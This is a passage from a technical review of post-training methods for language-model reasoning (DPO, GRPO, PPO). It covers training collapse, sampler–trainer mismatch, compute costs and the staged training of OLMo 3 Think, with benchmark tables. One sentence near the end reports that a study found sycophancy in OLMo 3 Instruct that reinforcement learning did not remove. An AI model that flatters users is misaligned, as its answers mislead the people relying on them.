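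*What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus, but also reports a run that Clip-Cov did not save, in which responses collapsed in length. Yu, Li and Wu saw a worse failure, in which a 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses ran to the token limit, and the share containing a properly marked answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response failed, most updates carried no learning signal, so the run never recovered. This was a single run with one random seed, so it does not show how often such failures occur.

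Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy loss with both algorithms, so using online DPO does not avoid it. Xiong, Shi and colleagues found a related problem in iterative DPO, where samples quickly became less varied as the share of correct ones rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. When all the samples came from the current model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%. It reached 51.2% when a third of them came from the previous round's model, so slightly older samples can help once a model has become very consistent. A $\beta$ of 0.1 also worked better than 0.01, which gave a larger gain at first but reduced variety too soon.

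### Unreliable advantages

PPO's critic adds a source of error that neither DPO nor GRPO has. If the critic predicts a 90% chance of success for a partial solution whose real chance is 50%, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.1 instead of +0.5 and a wrong one gets −0.9 instead of −0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ this only adds noise, because the prediction acts as a baseline. At lower values, the critic's later predictions also replace part of the reward, so its errors can bias the update. This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO did much better at $\lambda = 1$.

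The original GRPO normalises by response length, a step that Dr. GRPO removes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this normalisation made training less stable, and they suspect that it favours shorter responses by shrinking the gradients of long ones. A length-normalised likelihood term in DPO seemed to introduce the same bias, so changing the algorithm does not necessarily remove it.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, had three difficulties when they tried GRPO on a small, 3.8-billion-parameter model. One was that correct responses to the same problem ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, which made training unstable. They responded by keeping only prompts whose sampled responses had fairly similar lengths.

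Rewards within a group also caused instability. Discarding groups that were all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, was not enough, because groups that were 10% or 90% right still produced unstable gradients. Some hard problems needed 128 attempts to get one right answer. Under GRPO's formula, that one success gets an advantage of +11.3 and each failure gets −0.09, so a single trace accounts for half of the update. Xu and colleagues kept all the right responses and sampled an equal number of wrong ones, which makes every advantage +1 or −1. They also dropped prompts that the model solved too often, for example more than half the time.

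The model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during training but 0.6 during testing, and this mismatch hurt performance. Xu and colleagues lowered the training temperature steadily from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of the run and kept it there.

The final recipe put RL after two stages of training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and a stage of DPO. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions:

| After each stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
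|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| Large-scale training on R1 traces | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuning on selected traces | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| DPO on right–wrong pairs | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| RL with the three remedies | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

These scores show that the repaired RL stage worked, but not how much each of the three remedies contributed. The DPO stage used sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, far longer than in most DPO experiments. One pass at a small learning rate improved all three scores, so DPO can train on long traces without breaking down. The two stages started from different models, so comparing their gains doesn't show which algorithm is better.

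### When sampler and trainer disagree

Most RL systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The trainer therefore updates one policy using responses sampled from a slightly different one.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether a mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can by itself make a training run collapse. Its sampler, VeXact, matches the trainer's probabilities exactly. With a standard sampler, training reward for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, it reached 0.753. The runs used plain policy-gradient updates and differed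 only in the sampler, so the mismatch caused the collapse.

PPO's clipping does not solve the problem. In GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward eventually fell almost to zero when the old probabilities were the trainer's own estimates. It fell to about 0.4 when they were the probabilities recorded by the sampler, compared with 0.93 with VeXact. In a check of the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage.

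The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. A single token is sometimes enough to cause the problem. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports responses in which the sampler gave certain tokens a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave them as little as 0.01, while the two differed by about 0.001 on the remaining tokens. Strictly filtering out such data helped.

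The usual correction weights each token's update by $k$, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. This is exact for the token given the text before it, but a few enormous weights can swamp the rest. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limit the weight to

$$\min\big(k,\; 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is a setting unrelated to the one in PPO. With $\lambda = 1$, a token at 10% can have a weight of up to 1.9, but one at 90% only 1.1. The limit is tighter for confident tokens because the same numerical disagreement moves their ratio less, so a large ratio is more suspicious. The method had the highest average on five maths benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tried.

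Other remedies reduce the disagreement itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) summarises two. One makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks, and the other replaces BF16 with the more precise FP16 number format in both programs.

DPO has an advantage here because its loss uses only probabilities computed by the trainer, not the sampler, even in online DPO. But small weight changes may still affect the trainer and the sampler differently, and none of these studies measured whether that harms DPO.

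### Where answers lose their variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Its Think and Instruct versions both go through SFT, DPO and RL, but on different data, while the RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to RL. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses and measured how far the final answers differed in meaning. The figures show changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

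| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most diversity in both versions that used it. The drop was larger in Think, possibly because it learned from the traces of only two teacher models, and this drop left DPO little to remove. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint but used more varied sources and kept more diversity, and DPO then removed much of that extra diversity. The effect of DPO therefore depends heavily on the data and on how much diversity earlier stages have left. The same is true of RL, which slightly increased diversity in Think but reduced it in Instruct by 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

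RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that RL preserves variety than it appears, because these models had changed much less than Think. They got 49–61% of GSM8K problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Some of the diversity that Think lost consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so two different derivations of 8 dollars could count as nearly the same answer. For training on maths, variety among correct derivations matters more, because it gives later rounds something new to learn from.

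## What each method costs

Fresh samples, larger groups and sampled step scores have all improved results in some experiments, but they all require the model to generate more text. The resources needed for training depend mainly on the models held in memory, the tokens generated, the tokens trained on, and the time hardware spends waiting for the longest response to finish. Offline DPO needs few resources mainly because its training loop generates no text, so the hardware never waits for responses.

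### Models in memory

Classical PPO uses four models, as Besta and colleagues set out: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Trainable models take up most of the space because the hardware also stores their gradients and the Adam optimiser's running averages. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per trainable weight and 2 bytes per frozen one. For models of 7 billion parameters, that gives:

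| Method | Trainable models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, critic | reward, reference | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward, reference | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | policy | none | 112 GB |

The form of GRPO that many reasoning developers now use keeps fewer models in memory than DPO does. But any method that generates text also needs a cache to store intermediate results for every earlier token. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, needs about 0.5 MB of cache per token, or 10 GB for one response of 20,000 tokens. Many newer models need several times less because their attention heads share the cache.

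### A budget for short and long responses

Suppose a trainer has 8,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model and enough time for six passes. Offline DPO samples eight responses per problem once, then trains on the same pair in every pass. Online DPO samples eight new responses per problem in each pass and trains on one pair. GRPO also samples eight new responses but trains on all of them. The budget rests on these assumptions:

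- Generating a token takes two operations per weight, and training on one takes six. DPO needs two more for its reference model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule for DPO. Attention adds 2% to these figures at 1,000 tokens and 37% at 20,000.
- Each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes of memory per second, roughly like an NVIDIA H100. It has 60 GB free for the cache, which is an eighth of the size given above.
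- All responses are equally long, every problem yields a pair, checking is free and nothing ever waits.

| Method | Responses generated | Responses trained on, with repeats | GPU-hours at 1,000 tokens (generating + training) | GPU-hours at 20,000 tokens (generating + training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 64,000 | 96,000 | 0.6 + 3.8 = 4.4 | 104 + 103 = 207 |
| Online DPO | 384,000 | 96,000 | 3.8 + 3.8 = 7.6 | 625 + 103 = 728 |
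| GRPO | 384,000 | 384,000 | 3.8 + 11.4 = 15.2 | 625 + 308 = 933 |

Making responses 20 times as long multiplies GRPO's training time by 27 but its generation time by 164, because memory limits how many responses the GPU can generate at once. To add one token to each response in progress, the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights and every response's cache. With 1,000-token responses, it can work on about 900 at once, so each read of the weights produces about 900 tokens, and arithmetic speed limits generation to about 28,000 tokens per second. With 20,000-token responses, only 45 fit in memory, and the rate drops to about 3,400. Training avoids this slowdown because the text already exists, so the GPU can process all of its tokens in parallel.

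Switching from GRPO to online DPO saves a smaller share of the time when responses are longer. At 1,000 tokens, online DPO takes half as long as GRPO because it trains on a quarter as many responses. At 20,000 tokens, it takes 78% as long because both methods generate the same text. With responses this long, most of the saving comes from sampling less, which offline DPO does. GRPO with groups of two, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, would also sample less and would take about 233 GPU-hours here.

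### What developers have measured

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the GPU-hours for each stage of Olmo 3. The final runs for its long-reasoning Think versions took:

| Model size | DPO | RL, training | RL, generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 |
| 32 billion | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 |

RL took 34 times as many GPU-hours as DPO for the smaller model and 145 times as many for the larger. These ratios overstate the difference between the algorithms. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage made one pass over 200,000 pairs of responses, which two other models had written beforehand. Morrison and colleagues count the time spent generating those responses separately, in a total of 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip. That total also covers data for the other stages.

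The budget above is optimistic compared with the RL figures. The rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and 8.7 billion tokens reached the smaller model's trainer. That is about 500 tokens per second for each generating GPU, a seventh of the rate the budget assumes, even though the budget assumes longer responses. Some of the shortfall is text the developers discarded when they dropped unanimous groups. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, and the training GPUs were idle roughly 75% of the time.

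Counting the experiments before the final run narrows the gap between RL and DPO. Morrison and colleagues attribute 97% of DPO GPU-hours to development, because the team tried many candidate recipes, and 91–93% of RL GPU-hours. Across all versions of Olmo 3, RL took 59 times as long as DPO in the final runs but 21 times as long with development included. The team saved compute by choosing the prompts for its long-trace DPO data through experiments on responses without long reasoning.

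The ratio was smaller when researchers trained with both methods on the same task, as Jiao and colleagues did on logic problems. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a paper on information extraction, DPO took about 33 hours on one H100, while GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 5 to 10 times as many GPU-hours.

### Six rounds of DPO on 8,000 problems

The best-known claim that DPO can match RL at a fraction of the cost comes from Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They ran six rounds of DPO on right–wrong pairs, sampled afresh from the current model each time. They called the result DPO-VP, for "verifiable pairs", and compared it with models that other groups had trained from the same starting point. The averages cover five maths tests:

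| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Average | Average without AMC23 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 64.8% | 37.5% | 32.0% | 30.6% | |
| DPO-VP | iterative DPO | 74.8% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 43.4% | up to 96 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | iterative DPO, 200,000 problems | 76.8% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 43.1% | |
| GRPO-Zero | GRPO | 76.2% | 55.0% | 43.7% | 40.9% | |
| SimpleRL-Zero | PPO | 78.0% | 60.0% | 46.9% | 43.6% | 1,152 |
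| PURE-VR | RL with PURE's credit rule | 79.8% | 60.0% | 47.7% | 44.6% | 192 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | PPO | 80.4% | 57.5% | 48.7% | 46.4% | |

The average supports the claim that DPO-VP performs about as well as the RL models, but it depends heavily on AMC23, a set of about 40 problems. DPO-VP leads SimpleRL-Zero there by 7.5 points, or three problems, and without that test DPO-VP falls from second to fourth among the six trained models. Each model gave only one answer per problem, so a three-problem gap could easily be chance. On the much larger MATH-500, DPO-VP trails SimpleRL and PURE-VR by 3 to 6 points.

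The choice of stopping point also favours DPO-VP. Its average was 44.5% after three rounds, 48.2% after six and 47.6% after seven, and the reported figure is from the sixth round, which scored highest on the tests themselves. The later gains depended on raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 in round four and 1.2 in round six. With the temperature held at 0.7, the average after six rounds was only 46.2%.

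How much compute DPO saves depends on which RL method it is compared with. Tu and colleagues used four A800s, a version of NVIDIA's A100 with slower connections between chips, for about a day. SimpleRL-Zero took 12 times as many GPU-hours, on faster H100s, but PURE-VR took only twice as many. Each DPO round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training, for a total of 72–84 GPU-hours over the whole run. Tu and colleagues put the time on a single GPU at two days in one place and three in another, and the hours per round fit three. Sampling took about 70% of the time even though solutions averaged under 900 tokens.

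Tu and colleagues describe response length as stable, but the average they report rose from 667 to 881 tokens. SimpleRL and PURE-VR averaged 777 and 807, so DPO was not unusual in producing longer responses. Unlike R1-Zero, none of these models began writing traces thousands of tokens long, and a 2,048-token limit would have prevented DPO-VP from doing so. Phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" became more common, but the untrained model had also used them.

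Their other experiments suggest that DPO mostly made good base models more reliable. One round of DPO on checked pairs raised the average on four maths tests from 56.7% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.0% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 25.4% to 25.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by ten points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88%. Deliberately flipping a few preference labels did little harm, but flipping many greatly reduced accuracy.

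In another experiment, a process reward model scored steps and was retrained each round, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.8% on the four tests after three rounds. The reward model's labels came from DeepSeek-V3 and took 7,500 queries per round, which a count of training GPUs leaves out. DPO-VP needed no such labels. On tests outside its training data, including code and Chinese maths, it averaged 51.4%, up from 46.0% before training. SimpleRL and PURE-VR averaged 47.9–52.7%.

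Tu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO lacks exploration and the potential to keep improving in long, large-scale training. Their result is good evidence that a small team can get most of RL's benefit on short solutions with one or a few GPUs. It is weak evidence about whether the same six rounds would be enough for a model that needs to learn to write long solutions.

### Training while responses are still being written

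RL developers have meanwhile found ways to waste less time. When generation and training take turns, training can't start until the slowest response in the batch is finished. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes continuous batching, which starts a new response whenever one finishes. Morrison and colleagues estimate that without it, 54% of Olmo 3's generating capacity would have been wasted. Asynchronous training reduces waiting further by having some GPUs generate continuously while others train on finished responses. *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that a slow response then delays only its own batch, though the developer needs separate GPUs for generation and training.

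The disadvantage is that responses can be several versions of the policy out of date. *DORA* (2026) states the usual safeguard as

$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

where $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the policy in training, $v(w_i)$ that of the policy that wrote response $i$, and $K$ the largest permitted gap. *Motif 3* (2026) sets a strict limit of one update and discards anything older. It also reweights each token to correct for the difference between the two policies.

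Looser limits save more time but can destabilise training. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that, without such corrections, the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is again the number of updates between refreshes. Refreshing a quarter as often therefore means cutting the learning rate to about a quarter, which could cancel much of the time saved. A smaller cut may only delay the collapse, so a short trial run can look stable when the full run would fail.

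Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found a way to use much older samples. They generated responses only four times in 4,096 updates, so $s$ was 1,024 instead of the usual 4. With GRPO's normal clip, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points across five models. A much wider clip restored fast learning at first, but training later collapsed.

They traced the collapse to wrong responses containing a token that the policy had since made extremely unlikely. The current policy would almost never reach the text after that token, yet GRPO kept lowering the probability of this text because each later token still looked normal on its own. Their method, μ-GRPO, ignores a wrong response once any token's probability drops below a ten-thousandth of its original value. The results, averaged over five maths tests, were:

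| Model | GRPO | μ-GRPO | GRPO, hours on four H200s | μ-GRPO, hours on four H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

μ-GRPO was 1.5 times as fast on average. The largest speed-up, on Qwen3-8B-Base, came with the only loss of accuracy. The R1 model, which already wrote long traces, gained least in speed. This makes sense because μ-GRPO generates as many responses as GRPO does and saves time mainly by switching between generation and training less often. In an asynchronous run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it cut the time from 22.3 hours to 17.4 and the trainer's idle time from 24.2% to 0.6%, with almost no change in accuracy.

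In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B row, ordinary GRPO took 95 GPU-hours and scored 81.0% on MATH-500. DPO-VP, which started from the same model, took up to 96 GPU-hours and scored 74.8%. DPO-VP may still have needed less computation, because GRPO ran on the H200, a much faster chip than the A800 used for DPO-VP, and Tian and colleagues used different training problems and allowed longer responses. But the twelvefold saving no longer holds when DPO is compared with a well-run GRPO.

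### Choosing which problems get rollouts

GRPO also wastes generation on groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28% of the MATH training problems. Their method keeps the total number of rollouts fixed but makes better use of them by giving more to the problems that need them. In one illustration with 16 rollouts for four problems, two problems produce mixed results after two attempts each, so the remaining 12 rollouts go to the other two problems, five to one and seven to the other.

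Other methods reduce the amount of computation. *sGPO* (2026) tests every problem before training, drops those that are trivial or that the model never solves, and sets a group size for each of the rest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced training from 22.3 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) to 7.3, plus 1.6 for the initial tests. Dropping problems accounted for 69% of the reduction in training. Two methods that estimate difficulty during training saved only 2% and 10%. These figures measure operations, not hours, so they may understate the initial tests' share of the time, because in the 20,000-token budget above, a GPU performs about a sixth as many operations per hour when generating as when training.

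*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) instead sets the number of rollouts for each problem as results come in. On models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it used 22% fewer rollouts than DAPO's approach of resampling until the batch is full, and 67% fewer when combined with another selection method. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also concentrates rollouts on problems with mixed results, and reports gains in both maths and code. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discards near-duplicate responses before the update and then samples fewer in later passes, which roughly doubled training speed for a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with diagrams.

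Allocating rollouts one at a time suits short solutions better than long ones, because each attempt must finish before the system can decide whether the problem needs another, and a 20,000-token response can take several minutes. Testing problems in advance avoids that wait, but the results go out of date as the model improves. Online DPO could use the same techniques, since it also needs both correct and incorrect answers to a problem.

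## Using preference optimisation before reinforcement learning

DPO on stored pairs takes much less time than RL, so a developer can run it first and start RL from a better model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual case for combining stages. Fine-tuning makes useful behaviour available, preference optimisation improves how the model ranks its existing behaviours, and RL on fresh samples corrects failures that appear only in the model's own attempts. Developers also hope that DPO can improve a model that no longer learns from imitation, and that the gains will last through RL. OLMo 3 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good test of both hopes because its developers published scores after each stage and also tried leaving out DPO.

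### The stages of OLMo 3 Think

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, with two passes over about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated most of the reasoning traces.

The second stage is one pass of DPO, on 200,000 pairs for the 32-billion-parameter model and 150,000 for the 7-billion one. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, both with thinking mode on. The developers filtered the chosen responses but left the rejected ones alone, on the theory that a wrong answer makes a useful contrast. Their loss divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

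$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

They set $\beta = 5$, which would be very large in ordinary DPO. Here the log-ratio is averaged over tokens, so a margin of 3 requires that average to differ by 0.6 between the two responses, for example if chosen tokens become about 35% more probable and rejected ones 26% less. Without the division by length, a long trace could reach a large margin with almost no change in any single token's probability.

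The third stage is RL on about 105,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and up to 32,768 tokens per response. It uses GRPO with most of the fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Checkers score responses to the maths, code and instruction-following prompts, while Qwen3-32B judges responses to general chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of the total. The rewards are therefore not all verifiable, although the stage is called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

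*Olmo 3* reports the elapsed time for the larger model. Fine-tuning took 36 hours, with four learning rates tested in parallel on 256 H100s each. A full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, although the work was spread over several days because the cluster was unstable. The first RL run lasted about five days on 224 GPUs, and the developers later continued it for another 21 days to produce OLMo 3.1 Think.

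### Learning from the gap between two models

The method for building the preference pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). They propose that a pair can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected response is worse than the chosen one. The "delta" is this gap in quality between the two responses.

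The paper's simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, DPO barely changed the average. The model had learned to write more headings because the preferred responses had more, but the pairs set no limit on how many.

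Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, on responses from pairs of small models. They always chose the larger model's response, without checking which was better:

| Pairs | Chosen model's own GSM8K | GSM8K after DPO | Chosen model's own MATH | MATH after DPO | Average of 11 tests after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 76.0% | | 31.2% | 57.2 |
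| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 75.7% | 81.5% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 77.7% | 83.4% | 63.1% | 42.6% | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, which GPT-4o judged | | 84.2% | | 42.6% | 63.0 |

The small Qwen models produced pairs about as useful as the original ones, which had cost around $10,000 to annotate with GPT-4o. But the Qwen model was weak only on average, and in mathematics it was twice as accurate as the student being trained. The GSM8K result with Llama pairs is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student gained 5.5 points even though the model that wrote the preferred responses was no better than the student.

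Geng and colleagues also analyse a simple classifier, logistic regression, to show why this can work. A student with weights $\theta$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. Two teacher models supply a chosen label $y_c$ and a rejected label $y_r$, each 0 or 1. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one, and the student's own prediction cancels from the gradient:

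$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)=(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

Inputs on which the teachers agree therefore have no effect. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the update points along the difference between the teachers' normalised weight vectors. If the chosen teacher is more accurate, this difference always points partly towards the truth, whereas imitating either teacher might pull a good student away from it.

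Whether the student improves also depends on the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their normalised weights that are perpendicular to the truth. The first small update helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

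For example, cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to a student that is right about 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. The left side is then 0.108. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the right side is zero and the student improves. If the chosen teacher errs in exactly the student's direction and the rejected teacher doesn't, the right side is 0.384 and the student gets worse. The proof works for most pairs of teachers because random errors in high dimensions are almost always unrelated. Language models learn from much the same web text, so their errors are probably less independent than random ones.

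OLMo 3's developers compared fine-tuning and DPO on the same preference data, starting from an early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that averaged 70.3% on ten tests. More fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5%, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 72.9%. On AIME 2024, the checkpoint scored 71.0%, compared with 61.0% after the extra fine-tuning and 75.7% after DPO.

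Their explanation is that the chosen responses were weaker than the traces the model had already learned from. This is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-32B's own average of 83.2% on those tests. Further fine-tuning can lower a model's scores even when the examples are no worse than its own answers. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers, its average fell from 63.9 to 62.7. The OLMo experiment does show that a model can learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses even when imitating the chosen ones no longer helps. It doesn't show that a weak teacher would have been enough for long reasoning traces, since Qwen3-32B was a strong one.

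Strong chosen responses can't make up for rejected responses that are nearly as good. In Geng and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, results improved as the quality gap between the two widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse, and both responses in the pair became less probable during training. OLMo's developers had a similar problem with the Instruct version. When they updated the pool of models that wrote the responses, the new pairs did no better than the old ones, probably because all the responses were now good. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst response raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4.

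The gap also reflects any other differences between the two models. Blank and colleagues found that one such difference was sycophancy in the Instruct version, which RLVR did not remove.

### What each stage added

The scores of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think after each stage were as follows. OMEGA tests mathematics, ZebraLogic logic puzzles and IFBench precise instruction following:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
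|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| OMEGA | 43.1% | 45.2% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| IFBench | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised scores more than the first 750 steps of RL did on both AIME tests, ZebraLogic and code. By step 2,300, RL had added more than DPO in every area except code and chat, and the developers say scores were still rising when training stopped. DPO slightly harmed instruction following, which RL greatly improved. On AlpacaEval, RL eventually erased DPO's entire gain.

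Some of RL's best results are on tests that resemble its training data. About half of the maths prompts used in RL came from OMEGA's training set, and the instruction-following prompts drew on IFBench's training set. The data used in the DPO stage did not match the tests this closely.

A table like this shows how each stage changed the model it received, but it can't show whether RL would have reached the same result without DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five paths: fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by DPO, fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and fine-tuning followed by both in either order. The study measures value preferences, not reasoning, but its design is the right one for this question.

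### Leaving out DPO

OLMo's developers ran four of those five paths on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of RL where it was included. They did not report the path with RL before DPO:

| Stages | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | IFEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 57.9% | 77.9% | 70.1% |
| SFT, DPO | 74.6% | 62.7% | 75.1% | 60.6% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
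| SFT, RL | 70.0% | 62.4% | 70.7% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 73.2% | 64.2% | 73.4% | 62.9% | 82.3% | 74.1% |

In *Olmo 3*, using DPO before RL gave the best final model, which averaged 2.2 points higher than the one that skipped DPO. The paper also states that RL brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after fine-tuning, but its averages don't support this. RL added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after fine-tuning, a difference small enough to be noise.

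The gains from DPO and RL overlapped much more on reasoning. Averaged over the first four tests in the table, RL added 3.3 points after fine-tuning but only 0.2 after DPO. DPO without RL scored 1.7 points higher than RL without DPO. Most of RL's gains after DPO were on other tests, such as instruction following.

The comparison used one training run per path and one round of evaluation, so small differences on single tests mean little. A longer RL run might also have closed the gap, given how much the larger model improved between steps 750 and 2,300. But skipping DPO would free up little compute for a longer run. Morrison and colleagues calculate that the final DPO run for the 7-billion-parameter model used about as many GPU-hours as 40 steps of its RL, not including the time Qwen3 took to write the pairs.

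The developers also plotted scores during RL for the models with and without DPO. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where RL did little to improve scores. On OMEGA, which RL targeted directly, the two models ended up level, and on AIME 2025 the model without DPO nearly caught up. A preference stage may therefore matter least for problems where the trainer has checkers and plenty of prompts.

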